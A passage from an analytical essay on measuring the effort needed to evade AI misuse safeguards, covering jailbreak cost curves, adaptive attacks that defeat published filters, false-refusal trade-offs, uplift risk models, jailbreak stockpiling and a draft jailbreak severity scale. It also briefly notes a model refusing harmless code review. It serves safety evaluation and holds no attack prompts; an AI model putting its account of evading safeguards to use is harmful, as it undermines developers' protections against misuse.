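| Ten people, 200 different answers each | 20 | 2,000 |

By the time to the first answer, A looks 20 times as strong as B. For one person who wants 200 answers, A is ten times cheaper to misuse, and for ten people who share the jailbreak it is 100 times cheaper. In general, if F is the one-off cost and v is the cost of each further request, then r requests cost

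F + v × r.

A single figure for "time to jailbreak" mostly measures F. If a developer reports F and v separately, readers can calculate the total for the kind of misuse they are worried about.

Patching makes an attacker repeat work that would otherwise be done once. Suppose the attacker on A can use only ten answers a day, and the developer blocks the current jailbreak every night. Getting 200 answers takes 20 days, so the attacker has to find 19 new jailbreaks. If each takes d hours, the total is 20 + 19d hours. With d = 2, this is 58 hours, and misusing A still takes much less time than misusing B. A takes longer to misuse than B only when d is more than about 9.5.

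A developer can patch only the jailbreaks it knows about. AI Frontiers reports that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Someone who finds a jailbreak and uses it quietly may therefore have to put in the effort only once, even if the developer patches the system every day.

### Attacks that don't fit the defence

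Safeguards look strong when the attacks weren't designed for them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one defence, the success rate rose from a reported 2% on a benchmark's fixed attacks to 96% with an adapted attack. The most resistant of the four filters tested still let 71% of attacks through.

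Not all of the 12 defences are misuse safeguards, since many protect against prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. But a method for training models against harmful requests did no better than the others, and the adapted attack worked on every request in the test.

These results show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence that a defence is strong, but they don't measure how much effort it takes to break one. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computation, and write that they did not aim to study how hard each defence is to break. In their view, a defence that falls to a cluster of processors running for 24 hours doesn't offer the kind of security that cryptography does. That is a reasonable standard for security, but a cost curve has to distinguish a defence that lasts 24 hours from one that lasts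 a minute. Nasr and colleagues also warn that their figures may not be comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's original test procedure.

Using the same attacks on every system doesn't make the comparison fair. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* emphasises that FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions, which meant a shared pool of fixed attacks built mostly from public techniques. A developer that has trained its safeguards on those techniques will do well, whether or not the safeguards would stop a new attack. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test. For a fair comparison, attackers should get the same amount of time to adapt to each system, even though they will end up using different attacks.

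### What attackers know about the design

An older design has usually had more public scrutiny, so attackers can read about its weaknesses instead of finding them, as in the UK AI Security Institute's 10-minute jailbreak. If testers attack a three-year-old system and a new one on the same day, part of the difference in effort comes from the older system's three extra years of scrutiny.

In one test, Nasr and colleagues attacked a defence that relied on attackers not knowing about a hidden check. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

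To compare the designs themselves, testers can give attackers full documentation for both and exclude jailbreaks that are already public. To compare the risk today, they should let attackers use everything they can find, including those jailbreaks. A system can do well on the first comparison and badly on the second, so testers should state which one they made.

### The ability of the attacker and the model

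The measured effort of evasion also depends on the model behind the safeguards. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the attackers' refusals, then gave them up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Attackers usually did well against targets that scored no higher than they did, but success fell sharply once the target was more capable.

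Panfilov and colleagues describe the relationship with a formula. Let a be the attacker's exam score and t the target's, both between 0 and 1, and let logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). The gap in ability is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t),

and for the typical target in their study,

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × δ − 0.79.

For an attacker that scores 0.62, about the level of the best attacker in the study, the formula gives a success rate of 51% against a target that scores 0.50, 31% against one that scores 0.62, and 9% against one that scores 0.80. A team that tests last year's product and this year's could therefore find the new one much harder to break even if the developer had done nothing extra to protect it.

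The formula isn't reliable enough to correct for such differences. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted, probably because of how their developer trained them. Panfilov and colleagues excluded all four when they estimated the typical relationship. Exam scores are also a rough measure of jailbreaking skill. In addition, the automated attackers started over on each request, while a person would reuse what worked. The UK AI Security Institute found only a weak link between capability and resistance when it used attacks written by people.

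The safest way to compare two safeguard designs is to test them on the same model. Anthropic didn't do this when it compared its classifier designs. The old design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the two-stage system protected Claude Opus 4, and the final system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the difference between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 matters much, because earlier tests had shown that the classifiers account for most of the system's robustness. This is plausible, but they could have checked by running one design on both models.

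### Order and unequal effort

People get better with practice, so a team that tests two systems will usually have an advantage on the second. In an invented example, a team would need 12 hours to break system A and 8 hours to break system B with no practice on the other. Experience with either system saves 4 hours on the other.

| Order | Hours on A | Hours on B | A appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 12 | 4 | 3 times as hard |
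| B first | 8 | 8 | Equally hard |
| Average of both orders | 10 | 6 | 1.7 times as hard |

If half of the teams start with A and half with B, the averages preserve the true difference of 4 hours, but not quite the true ratio of 1.5. The averages are also skewed if practice on A helps with B but not the other way round, for example because a jailbreak for the stronger system also works on the weaker one. In that case, testers should use only each team's results on the system it attacked first.

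Testing one design more than another also distorts the comparison, because attackers get more chances to succeed against it. Anthropic's red team members, for example, sent the old design three and a half times as many queries as the final one. A tester who has kept a timestamped log can correct for this by comparing the two curves only up to the point where the shorter test ended.

### Ratios with a lower bound in them

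A tester who breaks one system but not another can't calculate how many times stronger the second one is. FAR.AI's launch post says that the cost of a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models, but the upper end of that range is only a lower bound on the cost for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The size of this ratio depends on how long FAR.AI searched, because its bound is proportional to the number of attacks tried without success. In chemistry, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $102, and the bound of $14,200 is 139 times as much. With the same models, if the team had stopped after 100 random attacks instead of 1,000, the bound would have been about $1,420 and the ratio 14. If it had tried 10,000 and still found nothing, the ratio would have been about 1,390.

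If the bound were sound, it would be fair to report the result as "at least 139 times", but that figure shouldn't be treated as an estimate.

### Matching false refusals

A filter that blocks every request has an infinite evasion cost but is useless. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, point out that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Less extreme versions of this problem affect any comparison of classifiers.

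A classifier typically gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks. Lowering this threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless requests. Each classifier therefore has many cost curves, one for each threshold, and a comparison between two classifiers depends on the thresholds chosen.

| False refusal rate | Hours to break A | Hours to break B |
|---|---|---|
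| 0.05% | 10 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 18 | 25 |
| 0.4% | 40 | 45 |

B is better at every setting. But if A's developer chooses a false refusal rate of 0.4% and B's developer chooses 0.05%, a test of the two products will give 40 hours for A and 15 for B. That result correctly shows which product is harder to misuse today, but it would mislead a developer deciding which classifier to build.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tried to compare their designs at equal refusal rates. They set the thresholds of the old design and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of a million chats with ChatGPT, and set the second stage of the two-stage system the same way. On Anthropic's own traffic, the refusal rates were lower and differed between designs.

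| System | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|
| Early-2025 system | 0.38% |
| Old design, as retested | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 0.036% |
| Final | 0.050% |

For a service with ten million requests a day, lowering the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% would reduce refusals from 38,000 to 5,000 a day. The 0.38% figure can't be paired with the 4,720 hours of attacks in Anthropic's first programme, because the version that red team members attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

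Uneven refusal rates affect some of Anthropic's comparisons. In production, the old design refused almost twice as often as the exchange classifier, which should have made it harder to break. But red team members found more vulnerabilities per query in the old design, so a stricter threshold can't explain the exchange classifier's better result. The final system refused about 40% more often than the two-stage system, so a stricter setting could account for some of any advantage it has.

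Refusal rates in production include harmful requests that the system was right to block. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and the final system caught all of them, a fifth of its refusals would be correct. The mix of requests also changes over time. A low average rate can hide frequent wrongful refusals for one group. Cunningham and colleagues found that their linear probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their other classifiers did. Two designs that each refuse 0.1% of general chat could refuse biologists' requests at very different rates, so testers should match refusal rates on specialist requests as well.

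Comparisons also need to account for how much computation the safeguards use, because a developer with unlimited computing power could have several large models check every answer. The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the old design, while the final system used 3.5% as much as the old design. Anthropic developed the later systems mainly to reduce this computation.

### When a blocked request still gets an answer

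Some systems, such as Claude Fable 5, send a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. This makes it harder to count fulfilled requests, because the weaker model may answer the easier ones well enough to be counted as fulfilling them.

In an invented example, an attacker sends 50 requests, 20 of which a weaker model can answer. System X refuses the requests it blocks, and the attacker gets 16 answers, 10 of them to requests the weaker model can't answer. System Y passes blocked requests to the weaker model, and the attacker gets 26 answers, 20 from the weaker model and 6 from the stronger one. Y looks much worse by total answers but better if only the 30 harder requests count, because the attacker gets answers to 6 of them instead of 10.

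Brown and colleagues offer a way to decide which count to use. They define the uplift from a strong model as

uplift = share of tasks completed with the strong model's help − share completed with a weak, unsafeguarded model alone.

If the weak model can already do most of the tasks, the uplift must be small, even if the strong model's safeguards fail completely. Many request sets are this easy. Brown and colleagues tried a simple template attack on the chemical, biological and cybercrime requests in HarmBench, and most of the models scored above 80%. To build a harder set, they kept only questions that weak models usually got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and strong models that rarely refuse answered the same way. Only 50 biology questions remained from 4,800 candidates.

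Leaving out the weaker model's answers is justified only if attackers could get equally helpful answers from a source they can use freely.

Sending flagged requests to a weaker model also reduces the harm done when a harmless request is flagged by mistake. A biologist whose harmless question goes to a weaker model still gets an answer, so the developer can set a stricter threshold than one whose system refuses outright. Matching the two systems at the same rate of blocked requests would ignore this advantage. It would be fairer to match them by how much useful help ordinary users lose.

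Comparison is also difficult when developers remove dangerous knowledge from a model, either by filtering its training data or by making it unlearn specific facts. Clymer and colleagues list both methods, though they describe unlearning as fragile. Testers normally grade an attacker's answer against what the same model would say without safeguards. If the model lacks the knowledge, that unsafeguarded answer is poor too, and an attacker who obtains an equally poor one gets full marks. The curve would rise quickly even though the attacker had learned little. To compare such a model with one that relies on classifiers, testers need to grade both against the same reference answers.

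### What the MLCommons benchmark standardises

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has tried to make jailbreak tests comparable. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests in 11 categories to eight open-weight models, first as written and then reworded using known attacks. They graded every answer by the same standard, with the same set of automated judges. The main result for each model is its "resilience gap", the increase in the share of harmful answers when the requests are reworded. Across all the models, that share rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points.

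The benchmark standardises requests, attacks and grading. It also holds effort equal by keeping it to a minimum. The tester sends each rewritten request once, without following up or adapting it to the model's reply. The result is one point near the low-effort end of a cost curve, and it can't show how much longer a persistent attacker would need to get past one model than another. The test covers only open-weight models, so it leaves out account bans and patches.

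Some of the results show why one point isn't enough. Three of the larger models gave fewer harmful answers to the rewritten requests than to the plain ones. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may not have understood the rewritten requests, that the judges may not have understood disguised answers, or that the models may have recognised the attack. The benchmark can't separate these explanations, but they imply different amounts of effort for an attacker. If the models didn't understand a request, an attacker could get around that by writing more simply, but if the judges didn't understand an answer, the attack had already worked and they missed it.

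The judges are another source of uncertainty. On a set of answers labelled by people, they passed 16.4% of the harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. If the second figure applied to the whole benchmark, a perfectly safe model would appear to give harmful answers 37.9% of the time, but the measured average under attack was half that. The labelled answers must have been much harder to judge than the typical benchmark answer, so these error rates cannot be used to correct the scores.

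The benchmark's average gap fell from 19.8 points in an earlier release to 7.57. Maple and colleagues warn that this isn't direct evidence that models have become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judges all changed. They also keep the attacks secret so that developers can't train against them.

MLCommons could add a measure of effort without running new tests. Its records show which attacks worked on which requests, so it could plot the share of requests fulfilled after one attack, two attacks, and so on, averaged over random orderings of the attacks. This would be a cost curve for an attacker who works through a fixed list, but measuring attackers who adapt would take a separate test.

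### A fair comparison

A better test would use only requests that are new to both developers and that both intend to block. The testers would put both sets of safeguards around the same model, or at least grade all answers against the same reference. They would match the thresholds using the same harmless traffic, including specialist questions, and publish what each system costs to run.

Every attacker would get the same documentation, tools, pay and number of hours for each system, and would be free to adapt their methods to it. Each attacker would start with a randomly chosen system. Bans and patches would either work as they do in the real products or count as added time, under the same rules for both systems. For each fulfilled request, the testers would record the hours, queries, computation, dollars and accounts used so far, and which model wrote the answer.

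The testers would then publish the whole curve for each system with an interval around it. One way to get the interval is to draw a new group of attackers at random from the original group, allowing repeats, redraw the curve, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the curves gives the interval. The testers should draw attackers rather than individual successes, because one person who finds a universal jailbreak will produce many successes at once.

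Such a test would need a lot of people. Suppose attackers succeed h times as often per hour on one system as on the other. With two equal groups of attackers, one for each system, a standard formula from survival analysis gives the number of successful attackers needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln h)².

Detecting a twofold difference in evasion effort between two systems requires about 66 successful attackers in total, and detecting a fourfold difference requires about 17. If half of the attackers succeed within 40 hours, detecting a twofold difference takes about 130 people and up to 5,300 hours, slightly more than Anthropic's whole first programme. Having everyone test both systems would double the hours but let researchers compare each person's results directly, which should reduce the number of people needed.

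The strongest safeguards are the hardest to compare in this way because so few attackers succeed. Testers can set a lower target, such as the first fulfilled request instead of most of the set. If nobody reaches that target on either system, the test gives only a lower bound on the effort each one takes to evade, which isn't enough to rank them.

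## What does an evasion cost curve say about the risk of misuse?

Even a fair comparison shows only which system takes more effort to misuse. To decide whether a system is safe to release, a developer also needs to know how many people would try to misuse it, how long they would persist and how much the system would help them. Clymer and colleagues combine these quantities in an uplift model, a calculation that turns evasion effort into an estimate of the harm an AI system adds. Some cases are easy to judge without this calculation. For example, if attackers would spend more time on jailbreaking than the answers would save them, the system adds little risk.

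### From evasion time to expected harm

The uplift model needs these inputs:

- **a**, the number of attempts a year to cause the harm in question.
- **D**, the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- **T**, the time an attacker will spend before giving up. It varies between attackers, and f_T(t) is its probability density.
- **p(t)**, the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. It has three versions: p_none without the AI system, p_pre with the unsafeguarded model and p_post with the safeguards in place.
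- **Q**, the number of harmful requests an attacker would make per day to the unsafeguarded model.
- **E(r)**, the evasion time for r requests, which comes from the red team's curves.

Experts on the threat estimate everything except p_post and E(r), using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities for p_pre and Q. They then get p_post by shifting p_pre to the right:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

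Without safeguards, making r requests at Q requests a day takes r/Q days, so 30 requests at three a day take ten days. If evading the safeguards adds eight days, an attacker needs 18 days to reach the same chance of success they would have after ten days without safeguards.

The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt,

and the uplift is R_post − R_none, the damage expected with the safeguarded system minus the damage expected without it. The paper's printed formula for R_none contains p_pre, which must be a slip, because the paper defines p_none for exactly this purpose. A reader who followed the printed version would get a negative uplift whenever safeguards delayed anyone.

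### A worked example

Suppose a harmful project needs 90 answers, and an attacker can use three a day. The project takes 30 days with an unsafeguarded model and 120 days without AI. Suppose also that the time attackers keep trying follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so the share who last at least t days is e^(−t/30). Attackers make 20 attempts a year, one in ten completed projects succeeds, and each success does $50 million of damage.

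| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that last long enough | Expected damage per year | Added by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 120 | 1.8% | $1.8 million | – |
| No safeguards | 30 | 36.8% | $36.8 million | $35.0 million |
| One day of evasion | 31 | 35.6% | $35.6 million | $33.8 million |
| 20 days of evasion | 50 | 18.9% | $18.9 million | $17.1 million |

Safeguards that take an attacker 20 days to evade remove about half of the added risk. If a universal jailbreak takes only a day to find, about 97% of the added risk remains, because one more day hardly matters to somebody prepared to work for a month. The safeguards would have to add 69 days of work to cut the expected damage by 90%.

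The 20 days could be a single search of 160 working hours for a universal jailbreak, after which the requests take no further effort, or just under two hours of work on each of the 90 requests. A system with no universal jailbreak may therefore protect well even if each request is fairly easy to get answered.

The same calculation applies to the UK AI Security Institute's tests of biological safeguards. In this example, an evasion time of ten minutes would reduce the expected damage by less than 0.1%, and seven hours, counted as most of a working day, would reduce it by about 3%, so the forty-fold improvement looks small on this measure. But those were an expert's hours. If a novice needed 20 times as long, the seven hours would become 17.5 working days and the reduction would be 44%. The result depends heavily on how expert time converts to novice time, which nobody has measured.

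### How much depends on the other inputs?

The answer also depends on how persistent attackers are. If their mean persistence were 90 days instead of 30, the same 20 extra days of evasion would reduce the expected damage by 20% instead of 49%. The shape of the persistence distribution can matter even more. If nine in ten attackers gave up within three weeks and the tenth would carry on for a year, moving the finish from day 30 to day 50 would stop nobody. Experts have very little evidence to choose between these assumptions, since few people who plan mass harm have had their persistence measured.

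Using the average evasion time can also understate the risk. If half of attackers need one day and half need 39, the mean is 20 days, and 22.8% of attempts last long enough to get past the safeguards. If every attacker needed exactly 20 days, 18.9% would. The fast attackers add more risk than the slow ones remove, so the model uses the whole distribution of E(r).

The formula can understate risk when evasion takes a very long time. With 120 days of evasion, the project would take 150 days, and the formula would give a lower risk than with no AI at all. Some attackers might waste months on jailbreaking and then give up, but others would do the project without AI. A cautious developer would therefore set p_post to at least p_none at every point.

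Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but they still prefer it to no model. That seems right as long as the developer publishes results for a range of inputs, because in this example reasonable changes to the persistence assumption can more than halve the estimated benefit of the same safeguards.

### When a jailbreak becomes public

E(r) may fall sharply after release, even if the developer measured it correctly beforehand. Many more people can search for weaknesses once the system is available, and people with no harmful plans may publish what they find. Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless.

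In the simulation, attempts begin at random times. Until the jailbreak appears, each attacker's chance of success grows along p_post. When it appears, the simulation finds the point on p_pre where an attacker would have the same chance of success, and the attacker continues along p_pre from there. Many runs together give the expected harm on each day. (The printed pseudo-code adds the progress made before the jailbreak twice, which would overstate the later risk.)

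With the example settings, risk takes three months to exceed the developer's threshold. The developer has to respond within one month of a warning, so it has up to two months to notice the jailbreak. The three months come from invented inputs, and Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month limit as arbitrary, so neither number describes a real system. They suggest that developers rehearse their response before release, which would at least show whether a month is achievable.

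The speed of the rise depends on how the safeguards had been delaying people. In the worked example, if the 20 days of evasion are spread evenly over the 90 requests, everyone who is partway through can work 50/30 times as fast once the jailbreak becomes public, so the number of projects completed per day immediately rises by two-thirds. If the 20 days are instead a single search at the start, people who have finished searching gain nothing from the jailbreak, and people who are still searching need another 30 days to do the project. Completions therefore stay level for a month and then jump. A response that takes a month would be just in time for this jump, but if evasion had been spread evenly, it would come after a month of extra harm.

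The simulation assumes that a fully jailbroken system is as useful as the unsafeguarded model, which can overstate the risk because some jailbreaks make answers worse. It also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts. This can understate the risk, since a widely reported jailbreak could attract people who would never have looked for one. Doubling the number of attempts would eventually double the expected damage.

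### Harms that need few answers or little time

The uplift model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false but that developers can make all of them cautious. The table shows how well each assumption holds for a harm that needs only six answers and two days.

| Assumption | For a harm that needs six answers and two days |
|---|---|
| Success takes at least two weeks | False |
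| A fixed number of attempts a year, evenly spread | Doubtful, because a new jailbreak could set off a burst of attempts |
| Attempts are independent | Doubtful, because attackers can copy each other |
| AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | Doubtful, because time was never the main obstacle |
| Attackers make the same requests in the same order, only more slowly | Doubtful, because replacing one blocked answer changes a sixth of the project |
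| Attackers use a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more | False if they can use all six answers at once |

Clymer and colleagues count something as an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. This is the most damaging assumption here, because it means the model leaves out any harm that takes only two days to carry out.

The safeguards would do little against harms that need few requests. If each request takes just under two hours of evasion, that adds 20 days to a 90-answer project but only 1.3 days to a six-answer one. If attackers' average persistence stays the same, this delay reduces the expected damage from the short project by about 4%. Patches every 24 hours would affect only its second day, and a one-month response would come four weeks too late. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make for harms that need few requests,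 and leave harms that happen quickly as an open problem.

The assumptions can also fail for long projects. An AI system might make an attack more destructive instead of faster, which would change D. It might supply an idea the attacker would never have had. An attacker who is refused one answer might look it up in a textbook instead of evading the safeguard, which would make the measured E(r) too long.

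Clymer and colleagues recommend setting Q, the fixed number of requests a day, at an upper bound to stay cautious. This works if experts know that a project needs 90 answers, because a higher Q then shortens the project. But in the model's equation, experts estimate p_pre as a function of time. If they believe the project takes 30 days, raising Q from three to six raises the assumed number of requests from 90 to 180. With recurring evasion costs, the added delay doubles from 20 days to 40, and the share of attempts that last long enough falls from 18.9% to 9.7%. In this example, the higher Q makes the safeguards look almost twice as good, so it is not the cautious choice.

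### Sharing and stockpiling

In the worked example, if the first person to finish the 20-day search publishes the result, the share of attempts that last long enough rises from 18.9% back to 36.8%.

Continuous testing after release, which the UK AI Security Institute also favours, works well against publicly shared jailbreaks because the developer can read the same posts as the attackers. It is much less effective against jailbreaks shared in private groups, because the red team and the developer may never see them.

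Attackers also have a reason to keep a good jailbreak unused. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from 2026, sets out the trade-off. A jailbreak may stop working while its owner waits, but a later model may be able to do more valuable work. Let h be the jailbreak's half-life in months, and τ the number of months in which model capability doubles. The essay assumes that each doubling adds one more unit of value. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

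U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ),

which is highest at

Δ = h/ln 2 − τ,

or at zero if that number is negative. The essay uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, based on measurements by the evaluation group METR. A jailbreak with a half-life of three months is then worth using almost immediately. With a half-life of a year, the best wait is 13 months. The jailbreak would have a 47% chance of still working and be worth four times as much if it did, so waiting would nearly double its expected value.

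If attackers behave this way, the attacks developers see in use are weaker than the ones that exist. But the model should be applied cautiously. The essay cites an estimate that the typical secret software vulnerability survives for about five years. A jailbreak with that half-life would be worth holding for nearly seven years, and few attackers can plan that far ahead. Stockpiling also makes most sense for well-funded groups, whereas Clymer and colleagues are concerned with novices working alone.

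Members of a paid red team have less reason to withhold jailbreaks, because they earn money by revealing what they find. Withholding is a greater risk with bounties, since a participant who expects a jailbreak to become more valuable can decline to submit it. The essay's author also expects skilled people who currently have no interest in jailbreaking to take it up once models can do work they want done. A red team's results today can't include those people's attempts.

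### Switching to another model

Attackers don't have to break the best-protected system. Timm and colleagues warn that people stopped by one model's safeguards could look for another model that will help them, and their results show how much protection differs between companies.

Suppose two models are equally useful for the project in the worked example. Model A takes 20 days to evade and model B takes one. A well-informed attacker will use B, and 35.6% of attempts will last long enough. If A's developer doubles A's evasion time to 40 days, the total risk won't change, because the attacker will still use B.

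The added risk also depends on the baseline. Clymer and colleagues subtract the risk with no AI assistant. If A's developer instead subtracts the risk with B already available, then even a version of A without any safeguards adds only 1.2 percentage points, because attackers could have used B. Every developer with a competitor whose safeguards are as weak as B's could make the same argument, and together they would leave the public unprotected. The no-AI baseline avoids this problem but doesn't show how much a single company can reduce the risk. A developer would do better to report the added risk against both baselines.

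An attacker can't avoid the best model's safeguards by switching to another model if only the best model can do what they need. How long this holds depends on how quickly other models catch up. The UK AI Security Institute says that any given capability becomes cheaper to develop over time, which makes it increasingly difficult to ensure that every system with that capability has safeguards. In December 2025, it estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones.

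### Can a better score go with a more dangerous release?

A new model may be more dangerous than the old one even if its safeguards take twice as long to evade. Suppose attackers using the old model need 30 days to do the project and ten more to evade the safeguards, while those using the new model need ten days for the project and 20 for evasion. The total falls from 40 days to 30, so the share of attempts that last long enough to finish rises from 26.4% to 36.8%.

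Scores can also miss help that attackers get without a jailbreak. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* analyses safeguards that rely on what users write about themselves and their purpose, which an attacker can copy. If a system answers 95% of researchers' questions on a sensitive subject, an attacker who sends the same questions with the same explanation will also get answers 95% of the time, because the system receives identical text.

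The paper derives a minimum amount of help that attackers can get, in the worst case, from a system that still gives legitimate users useful answers. It concludes that a system can't combine useful capability, reliable safety and open access. Better classifiers can't remove that minimum when the text doesn't distinguish attackers from legitimate users. A credential that is hard to copy can help if it predicts how people will use the answers.

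A cost curve based only on plainly harmful requests would miss this kind of help.

### Does delay buy enough time?

The UK AI Security Institute accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse. It argues that strong protection on the most capable and widely used systems delays the point at which harmful uses become easy and common. The institute calls the resulting gap an "adaptation buffer", when defenders can use the same capabilities, governments can improve their rules and society can prepare.

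In the uplift model, this preparation would reduce D or the chance that an attempt succeeds, so even a modest delay can be valuable if people use it well. For example, when an AI company gives defenders early access to a model that finds software vulnerabilities, the defenders can fix some of those vulnerabilities before attackers have anything comparable.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines a similar argument about holding back open-weight models and finds that a delay should be judged by how fast defenders act compared with how fast adversaries find a substitute, rather than by its length. In one example, defenders deploy their protection at a rate of 0.5 and adversaries find a substitute at a rate of 4, so the head start has only an 11% chance of success within a one-year window.

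That figure matches a race between two events that happen at constant rates. If μ is the defenders' rate per year, λ the adversaries' rate and W the window in years, the chance that the defenders finish first and within the window is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)W)) = 0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) = 0.110.

Slowing the adversaries has a limited effect when the defenders are also slow. If the adversaries needed six months on average, the middle of the institute's range for open models, λ would be 2 and the chance would rise to 18%. Even if they never found a substitute, the chance would be only 39%, because defenders who need two years on average will usually miss a one-year deadline. If λ is 2 and the defenders also need only six months, the chance is 49%. An evasion cost curve can help to estimate λ but not μ, so the claim that safeguards give defenders time to adapt needs separate evidence that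 somebody is adapting.

Another reason to keep safeguards that skilled people can remove, according to the same paper, is that they still deter opportunistic users. This deterrence is easy to miss in the uplift model, because people who would give up after an hour never count as having made an attempt. Whether the safeguards are worthwhile depends partly on how much misuse they deter and how much they slow down defenders.

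### Rating a single jailbreak

The uplift model estimates the risk from a whole system, but developers and governments also need to decide how serious a single jailbreak is. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how little they agreed on. In one reported bypass, the model refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but agreed to fix it. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which the security researcher Katie Moussouris calls this "the model working as intended".

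Anthropic published a draft scale for such cases after it restored access to the model. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. It covers only cybersecurity. A finding gets a score on each of four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score is for work at the level of an expert, or for help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
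- **Breadth:** how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on. A method that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak in the first place.

Effort therefore counts twice. Discoverability covers the effort to find an attack, with full marks for a public method and zero for one that takes months of specialist work. Ease of weaponization covers the effort to reuse a known attack. This usefully separates one-off effort from recurring effort. However, discoverability also depends on whether an attack is kept confidential. A jailbreak that took ten minutes to find can score zero if a trusted reporter doesn't disclose it publicly, even though the next person may find it just as quickly.

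The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level but not lower it. For example, they can raise it if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak is more serious when combined with another open finding. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the method is.

Anthropic illustrates the last rule with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover it then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same result today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the vulnerability. A cost curve would record the same fulfilled request in both cases, because the model's answer is the same.

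This scale measures capability gain against what attackers can already use, so it raises the same problem as switching does. If several companies release equally capable models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them will score low on capability gain. These scores help a developer decide which finding to fix first, but they can hide growth in what attackers can do with all the models together.

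Adding the scores also departs from the uplift model, which multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. With addition, a jailbreak's wide availability can partly make up for a small capability gain, while with multiplication a small gain keeps the risk small unless availability is very high. Anthropic presents the scale as an early draft and has asked for criticism. One way to test the weights would be to compare the scale's ratings with the results of an uplift model. The scale can rate only jailbreaks that somebody has found and reported, so a red team's 1,000-hour search without success produces a point on a cost curve but nothing to rate.
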